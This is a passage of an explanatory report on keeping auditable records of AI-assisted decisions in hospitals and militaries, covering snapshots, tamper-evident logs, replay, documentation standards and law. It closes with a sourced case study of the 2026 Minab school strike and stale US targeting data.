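| Warnings | Each warning, who overrode it and why | "Lactate missing: run bedside test." Dr Osei overrode this at 2:26 pm because the only bedside analyser was in use for a cardiac arrest |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and on what grounds | Nurse Hall would treat now, because the patient is more confused than when he arrived |
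| Decision and decider | The choice, one person's name, the time, and what would change the choice | Dr Osei at 2:30 pm: wait until 3:15 pm, but treat at once if blood pressure falls |

Missing inputs are the easiest to leave out of the record, because software usually logs what it receives and logs nothing when a result doesn't arrive. The record should distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result is late, since the remedies differ.

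Dissent matters partly because it can contain evidence the program never had. This program doesn't take confusion as an input, so a reviewer will find it only in the nurse's objection. If nobody disagreed, the record should show whether anyone asked for objections.

Decisions not to act need records too. Otherwise a hospital will have the same problem as the bank in the earlier example, which never learned about the applicants it refused.

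### Why timing matters

The record from 2:30 pm shows an estimated risk of 3.8% and a lactate test on its way. At 3:10 pm the result comes back as 4, which puts the risk at about 6%. Dr Osei starts antibiotics, but the man ends up in intensive care. A month later, a reviewer runs the program with the lactate of 4 from his file and gets 6%. Without the 2:30 pm record, it would look as though the doctor had ignored the 5% policy.

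Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers judge the same facts. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A record can't remove this bias, but a hospital can give reviewers the 2:30 pm record without the outcome.

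Updates to the model cause a similar problem. If version 3.3 gives 5.4% for the same inputs, a reviewer who uses the current software will again think the doctor broke the policy.

Correcting a database improves later decisions but can erase the record of what earlier ones were based on. Engineers can avoid this by storing two dates with each entry, one for when the fact became true and one for when the database received it. Suppose a clinic opens in a former warehouse on May 1, and a clerk enters the change on June 10. A reviewer can then find out that the site was a clinic on May 20 but that the database still listed it as a warehouse. Knowing what the database listed helps the reviewer judge the person who relied on it, and the delay between the two dates helps in judging the people who maintain it.

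People will sometimes need to add to a record later, for example after an emergency that left no time to write. They should add a new entry, marked with the time it was written, and leave the original unchanged.

### Snapshots, tamper-evident logs and replay

A snapshot is a copy of the inputs as they stood when the system used them. A link to the patient's file isn't enough, because the file may change later. For each decision, the system has to copy only the entries it used and their dates, not the whole database. Storage is rarely the obstacle. If each snapshot takes 200 megabytes, 1,000 decisions a day need about 73 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives.

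Someone who fears blame may want to change a record afterwards. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record number i, H is the hash function, and the double bar joins the two pieces. If someone changes record 500, fingerprint 500 and all later fingerprints no longer match.

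An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after changing a record. The hospital should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside body at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, an administrator has at most an hour to rewrite a record unnoticed. The chain also does not prevent people from entering false information or failing to make a record. To find missing records, an auditor can compare the number of records with a separate count, such as the courses of antibiotics that the pharmacy issued.

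Replay means running the saved inputs through the saved version of the model and comparing the result with the recorded output. For a simple score, the two should match exactly. A neural network may give slightly different numbers on another computer because of rounding, so engineers should agree on a tolerance in advance. They also have to save the software that prepares the inputs, since a change in how it fills in missing values can affect the result more than a change in the model.

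Language models are harder to replay because many generate words partly at random, and a supplier may withdraw the version a hospital used. The hospital should save the full prompt, the documents the search found and the complete answer. If it can still run the same version, it can repeat the question 100 times. If the original recommendation appears in only 60 of the 100 answers, the decider was relying on an answer that could easily have been different.

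Replay also lets investigators change one input and see whether the output changes, or test a repair, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

### The documents behind the record

A decision record that names "Sepsis model 3.2" is of little use to a reviewer unless other documents describe that model and its data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard set of questions for the people who create a dataset. The questions cover why they made it, what it contains and what is missing, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses to avoid, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models, with sections on intended use, test results for different groups, and known limitations. A decision record can then refer to the exact version of each document instead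 of repeating its contents.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for provenance called PROV in 2013. It describes the history of information using entities (such as a report), activities (such as translating it), agents (the people or programs responsible) and the links between them. In the earlier example of the textile factory, the police officer's account and the journalist's article would both link back to the bread driver's original observation. Software could then count one sighting instead of three. This works only if every service that handles the information preserves the links, and PROV does not check whether they are true.

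American intelligence analysts have had to document their sources since 2007. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 206 required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting behind a judgement, according to *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The current version dates from January 2015, and FAS also lists a December 2024 supplement on citing public and commercially available information.

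ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of the Directive, requires sourcing information in every distributed version of a covered report, with limited exceptions. It names four forms:

- source reference citations, which are numbered notes
- appended reference citations
- source descriptors, which describe what affects a source's quality
- source summary statements, which assess the evidence as a whole

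Under the analytic standards in ODNI's *ICD 203*, source descriptors can cover a source's accuracy, age, access, motives and possible bias, as well as possible deception by an opponent. The standards also strongly encourage summary statements about the sources. These are valuable because, as *Show Your Work* (pangearesearch) points out, a reader with forty footnotes can't tell which sources the analysis depended on and which were background.

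A technical specification from ODNI puts citations in a form that software can process, partly so that collectors can see how often analysts use their reports. The same links should help analysts find every analysis that relied on a source who turns out to have lied. However, the Directive covers finished analysis, so a database entry or a recommendation from a fusion platform doesn't automatically come with citations.

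### How completely people fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model most needs to know its limitations and test results.

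*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covered 7,433 dataset cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least text.

Many of the neglected cards probably belong to hobby projects, so the low figures don't measure how well hospital or military suppliers document their products. A completed section can also be wrong or uninformative, so the high figure doesn't prove that the documentation is good. There appears to be no comparable public study of records of individual decisions. These records are usually confidential, which makes them harder to study.

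### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on this subject, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

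The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the Act, "providers" are the developers and sellers of AI systems, and "deployers" are the organisations that use them.

| Article | Main duty | What a reviewer may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers examine the origin, assumptions, biases and gaps of their training and test data | Anything about an individual decision |
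| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | The reasons for a decision |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Logs that the provider doesn't control or has since deleted |
| 26 | Deployers assign trained overseers, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative | Inputs that somebody sought but couldn't get |

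Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. These entries roughly match part of what a decision record would contain, and similar entries would be just as useful for a system that scores sepsis risk.

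Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is only six months. If a hospital keeps its logs no longer than that, a court hearing a case two years after an injury might be able to find out how the system worked in general but not what data it received that day. However, the Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which a hospital could reasonably take to mean years.

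These articles apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Cars and aircraft come mainly under separate industry laws.

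The Act exempts a system only when it is used purely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same image classifier to an army and a police force can't rely on the exemption for police use.

### Logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Some industries have narrower rules. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping in cars, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or detects a collision. The log shows whether the driver or the system was in control at each moment, but the recorder doesn't have to save camera images. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators would need the sensor data as well.

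### British and American defence policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires staff to record the provenance of data from collection until the AI receives them. Staff must also keep all data that influence the output under version control, and supply details of each model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses along with the model. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions about ethical risk, and each main defence organisation must submit an annual statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

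A reviewer with all of these documents could reconstruct most of the background to a decision. But JSP 936 doesn't appear to require a record of each decision, including any missing inputs and the reasons for overriding a warning. Its cover note describes it as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that JSP 936's monitoring duties have not yet become concrete contract terms, so a supplier may not be obliged to provide the logs.

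The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. It covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to a person may fall outside it. American forces keep an electronic folder on each target, but staff update these folders over time, so a later reviewer can use a folder to see what a commander knew on a given morning only if the system also saves old versions. No published American policy appears to require a fixed record of each AI-assisted recommendation.

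In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, propose that developers support each claim about a system with recorded evidence, including the origin of its training data, and recheck the claims after deployment. This would improve the decision to approve a system, but a commander who uses the system would still need a separate record of each strike decision.

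### Workload

The most common objection to detailed records is the time they take. At two minutes per record, documenting 1,000 decisions a day takes about 33 hours of work. In the earlier example of a team with seven minutes to verify each of 1,000 targets, this would leave five minutes per target for verification.

Software can fill in most fields of the record, including the inputs, their ages, the versions, the output and the warnings. People then only have to write the reasons for overriding a warning, any dissent, and what would change the decision. A hospital could require written reasons only when someone overrides a warning or the range includes the threshold. A strike on a building should always require the full record, because a team that doesn't have two minutes to explain why the building is a lawful target probably didn't have enough time to check.

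### Secrecy

Records can reveal informants, surveillance methods and patients' illnesses. This is a good reason to restrict access to records, but not a reason to keep none, since armed forces and hospitals already store equally sensitive files. A force can identify an informant by a code and keep the name in a separate system. It can also give an outside inspector only cryptographic hashes of its records, because nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable record from its hash.

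Suppliers' trade secrets are a different problem. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, imagine a military that buys a radar system for detecting small drones because its reported accuracy meets the required 85%. After the purchase, the manufacturer refuses to reveal how it designed and tested the system. It had trained the model only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee had manipulated the accuracy figure. A hailstorm triggers a false alarm, the commander responds too early, and an attack destroys the base.

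The scenario shows why buyers should demand access before they sign, though it is invented and so isn't evidence of how often this happens. Janssens and Middeldorp want suppliers to register their research design in advance and to register any later changes. If a supplier refuses, the buyer at least knows which field of the decision record will be empty.

### Legal exposure

A prosecutor or an injured patient could use the record against the people who wrote it, so lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible. The risk can also make people write for a future court instead of for their colleagues.

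The law of war judges commanders by the information they had or reasonably should have had, so honest commanders need evidence of what that information was. Janssens and Middeldorp warn that the commander in their scenario could take the blame for an error that began with the manufacturer. A record of the test figures he received would help to clear him. It would be less help to someone who had overridden three warnings without a reason, and it should not protect that person.

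Aviation offers a partial model. International rules separate accident investigation from deciding who is to blame, and restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside the investigation. Hospitals and armed forces could let safety investigators read the full record under similar protection. Courts can still order disclosure in some cases, so nobody should promise staff that a record will never be used against them.

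### How an auditor can spot an empty record

Under pressure, people fill in required boxes with phrases such as "clinical judgement" or "benefits outweigh risks". Reviewers will learn nothing from these entries, but a count of completed fields will still show 100%.

An auditor can test for this by checking whether a written reason fits its own case better than other cases. For example, if five patients' lactate results were missing, "clinical judgement" could belong to any of them, while "the only bedside analyser was in use for a cardiac arrest" probably fits one. The auditor takes 20 records at random, removes names and times, and separates each reason from the rest of its record. An independent doctor sees each reason beside five similar cases and picks the one it belongs to. Guessing would give about 4 correct answers out of 20, with about a 3% chance of 8 or more.

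Specific reasons can still be false, so the auditor should compare some of them with evidence the writer doesn't control, such as the analyser's log. To check the fields that software fills in, the auditor can rerun the saved model on the saved inputs for the same 20 decisions. If the outputs don't match the recorded ones, the hospital can't show what the doctor saw, even if the doctor explained the choice carefully.

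## What the Minab school strike and US strikes in Somalia show

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US targeting records still listed the school building as part of that base.

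The Pentagon had not released its investigation by September 22, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and The New York Times. Some of these officials may want to shift blame, so it matters who reported each fact and whether satellite images can confirm it.

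### A base becomes a school

Satellite images show that the school building and the base stood in one compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

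The school could be found without satellite imagery. It had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it also appeared in a list of Iranian businesses that Reuters checked.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database. These details come from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

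The Decoder also cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it was taken in about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, and a sharp enough picture would have shown a separate site with its own entrance. The picture's age therefore can't fully explain the strike. The label was probably older than the picture, and people may have interpreted the picture to fit the label. Someone who already believes a building belongs to a base can mistake a new fence for extra security and a sports field for a place for sailors to exercise.

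### Two databases and a warning

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). According to The Decoder, it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

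In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos suggests how the entry could have survived. The whole compound probably had one identification number in MIDB, with separate aiming points for its buildings, and planners may have copied these into a contingency plan that then went unused. This is conjecture, but it fits the other accounts. If it is right, a reviewer could have renewed the entry after confirming that the base was still active, without considering the school.

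In July CNN reported that both databases, MIDB and MARS, had carried a warning that analysts had to update information on Iranian targets before anyone used it. The fullest version of CNN's account is in 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the summary, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war. Analysts were short of time, so they started with the mobile targets that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, many less urgent entries were still out of date, including the one for Minab. Satellite images from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the school yard.

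Two sources told Cohen that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency" (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Common Dreams, also citing CNN, adds that senior officials had received messages about the state of the target list. All of these articles repeat CNN's reporting, so together they are no stronger evidence than its three unnamed sources.

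If the account is right, updating the information on launchers first was reasonable. The mistake was to strike the other targets before updating theirs. Delaying strikes on the fixed sites would have been a military disadvantage, but probably a much smaller one than letting launchers escape.

If every Iranian target carried the same warning, a commander could not have used it to find the one that had become a school. Alert fatigue may also have contributed.

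### Approval and attack

According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from the DIA's old classification without checking it against current images or intelligence. Albergotti's sources say the compound was probably a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners choose well in advance, from a list compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

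The military also has an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has publicly established whether that review included vetting.

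The missiles hit during morning lessons, sometime between 10:00 and 10:45. Just Security counts three missiles. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least two missiles and says they also struck a pharmacy next door.

Estimates of the death toll range from at least 157 to 182. Airwars gives the lowest figure, along with at least 95 wounded, in an assessment last updated in October. Just Security counted at least 165 dead in March, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a figure of at least 175 from Iranian authorities. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed. The Decoder gives the lowest estimate of children killed, about 120. Several of these figures are minimums,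 so they don't necessarily contradict the higher ones.

### The unpublished investigation

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By March 11, The New York Times was reporting a preliminary finding that the US was responsible. People who knew about the inquiry said it had not yet established why planners used outdated information or who failed to verify it (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*).

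Cohen reports that a general from outside CENTCOM led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM kept. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA usually examines all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was supposed to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected years of failures at several layers of the system.

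That explanation is plausible, since the trail goes back to at least 2019. But Cohen's sources say CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders were still launching strikes based on the same kind of records. CENTCOM could have warned others about the fault without deciding who was to blame.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said that week that old intelligence might have played a part, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

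### People, software or haste

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compile target lists. In their view, analysts missed the changes in the images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed sites already on a list. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. This argument concerns what software could have done if asked to search, and doesn't show what Maven did in February.

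Other accounts give software a larger role. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site had been added to an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". The article also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed to the strike.

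Software can contribute to such an error even if it didn't introduce it. If reviewers expected Maven to flag inconsistencies, they may have taken the absence of a flag as a sign the record was sound, which is a form of automation bias. Just Security raises a similar possibility, that the software made an old classification look better supported by analysis than it was.

Palantir, which builds Maven, can reasonably deny blame for the wrong label because the DIA oversees both databases. That defence would be weaker if Maven received the record's date and the notice to update it but did not show them to reviewers. Designers choose what appears on the screen, so they are at fault for leaving out a warning even when the data belong to someone else.

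CNN's account suggests that senior leaders acted hastily. It also conflicts with Albergotti's claim in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If both databases carried a notice that the information needed updating, the reviewers had reason for doubt.

These explanations can all be partly true. Evidence of how much each one mattered should be in military files, if someone saved it.

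| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The target's history | Whether planners had chosen the building years before, or Maven suggested it for the first day |
| A copy of the screen that reviewers used | Whether they saw the record's age and the notice to update it |
| Reviewers' training and instructions | Whether the military had told them to rely on Maven to find inconsistencies |
| Messages to commanders, and any request for vetting | Whether commanders knew that this entry was out of date, or only that many were |
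| A replay of the February software on the saved inputs | Whether Maven had enough information to flag the building, and whether it did |

For now, the database failure has the best support, because every detailed account includes it and satellite images confirm that the classification was wrong. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings depends on CNN's three sources. The evidence on Maven is the weakest, because officials' statements conflict and nobody has published its logs.

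### The Belgrade precedent

Stale data misled American planners long before Maven existed. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply agency a few hundred metres away. Just Security mentions reports that planners relied on an outdated map. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress in July 1999 that officers had also used a flawed method to locate the agency, and that none of the databases they checked had the embassy's correct location.

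The planners of the Belgrade strike had the wrong location for a real military target, while those at Minab had the right location but were wrong about who used the building. In both cases a later check failed because it relied on the same outdated information as the original decision.

### Was the verification adequate?

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security argues that this requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data, and that using years-old data is hard to reconcile with this duty when the site is fixed, the attacker can observe it, and ordinary commercial images show its new use. Human Rights Watch also concluded that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

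Feasibility depends partly on the time available, and CNN's sources say analysts had far too little. Lack of time would be a good defence for a strike on a launcher found an hour earlier, but it is much less convincing for a strike on a building that had probably been on a list for years, in a campaign whose starting date the attackers chose.

US doctrine also requires planners to verify a target's current status, according to Just Security. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. But he called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards, because the first images and intelligence a targeting officer receives are only the start of the work.

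A military lawyer also takes part in the process but could easily have missed the error. If the file describes a building as part of an active naval base, the lawyer will correctly conclude that such a building is a lawful target. Just Security therefore treats the failure as the system's rather than one person's. A legal review could catch this kind of error only if the lawyer also asked when someone had last checked the building's use.

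Just Security distinguishes two possible violations of the law of war: attacking a civilian building and failing to verify the target. A sincere belief that the school was a lawful target would not be enough if the attacker formed it negligently. Another question is whether anyone could have stopped the second and third missiles after the first one hit.

Proving a war crime would be much harder. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security argues that a mistake caused by an old database entry would fall well short of that standard. It considers prosecution more realistic under American military law, which allows a service member to be court-martialed for negligently failing to perform a known duty. Prosecutors would still have to connect the outdated entry to a particular person, which may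 be difficult if dozens of people had a chance to correct it over ten years.

In March, before CNN's July report, Just Security also considered it unlikely that commanders would be criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification. A general notice that Iranian targets needed updating is not a specific warning about this building, so it may not change that conclusion, but it does make it harder to argue that relying on the record was reasonable.

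### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since February, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Planners also have more intelligence from public sources and stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

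Each change addresses something that reportedly went wrong at Minab. An automated comparison with public maps, an option The Decoder mentions, might well have found a school with its own website. It would be less useful for a village clinic that isn't on any map. An opponent could also label a barracks as a school online, so a public listing should prompt a closer look rather than settle the question.

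The most important limitation is that Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so the flags could prevent individual strikes without fixing the original error. An analyst might see a flag, confirm that a building is now a clinic and remove it from that day's list. Unless someone also corrects MIDB, the database will still list the clinic as a military site next month. In 2019, too, an analyst recorded the correct information in a tool that was not linked to the official record.

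The simplest remedy is to require a correction or a documented rejection in MIDB before anyone can close a flag. More flags will help only if the DIA has enough staff to investigate them, and finding that staff may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

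The public accounts also give no figures for how many changed sites the new software finds or how many false alarms it raises. Running the software on the old Minab file would be a weak test, because its designers know the answer and probably had that case in mind. A better test would use a few hundred sites that are kept hidden from the developers and whose current use has been independently confirmed, including former bases that are now civilian.

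Refresh rules are likely to matter more than the flags. If a fixed target can't enter a strike plan until someone has confirmed its current use, it doesn't matter whether the software detects anything odd. But commanders would have to follow the rule even at the start of a war, which is when they reportedly set the warnings aside in February.

### Somalia and the missing comparison

Finding out whether software like Maven makes such errors more or less common requires comparing many strikes, not just examining one. Somalia looks like a suitable place for this comparison because US forces attacked the armed group al-Shabaab there both before and after Project Maven began in 2017.

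A simple comparison of civilian deaths before and after 2017 would be misleading, however. In March of that year, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then rose. Suppose 50 strikes before the change killed 10 civilians and 150 strikes afterwards killed 30. The deaths tripled, but the rate stayed at one for every five strikes. Even if the rate had doubled, the looser rules could explain it. Better reporting from the areas under attack could also raise the recorded count even if no more civilians were killed.

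Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes that did and didn't use the software during the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. But there are few strikes to compare. If 5% of strikes without the software harmed civilians and 10% of those with it did, researchers would need about 430 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 strikes a year, roughly the pace of the late 2010s, 430 strikes would take more than eight years.

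Such a comparison also requires a record of which strikes used the software, and the military may not have one. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in one night, in an operation that a senior official said had used AI. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a man named al-Rawi. Airwars reports that a spokesperson has since said the military can't tell whether particular strikes relied on machine learning. If the same is true of Somalia, a rise or fall in civilian deaths there is weak evidence for or against Maven. The military could fix this for future strikes by adding a field to each decision record for whether the strike used the software.

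### The procedure applied to Minab

| Step | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Decide how much certainty is enough | No public account describes a standard for targets with outdated records. Commanders approved them for "expediency", according to Cohen's sources |
| Know how inputs mislead | Stale target data had already caused problems in Belgrade and Syria, and auditors had criticised the database system in 2020 |
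| Check that test data cover the conditions of use | No test results are public for Maven on sites that have changed from military to civilian use |
| Grade and refresh the sources | An analyst noted changes in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database and nobody updated the entry, as The Decoder relates |
| Check the inputs before use | Both databases indicated that Iranian target data needed updating, according to CNN's sources. Analysts updated mobile targets first and did not reach Minab |
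| Bound the remaining uncertainty | There is no public sign that anyone did. If an entry is 99% certain at first and 3% of such sites change use each year, as in the earlier illustration, it has about a 73% chance of being right after ten years |
| Tell the person who decides | Senior officials reportedly received messages about the target list as a whole. Nobody has shown publicly whether they saw the age of this entry |
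| Record what was known | Investigators interviewed those involved and submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by September 22 |
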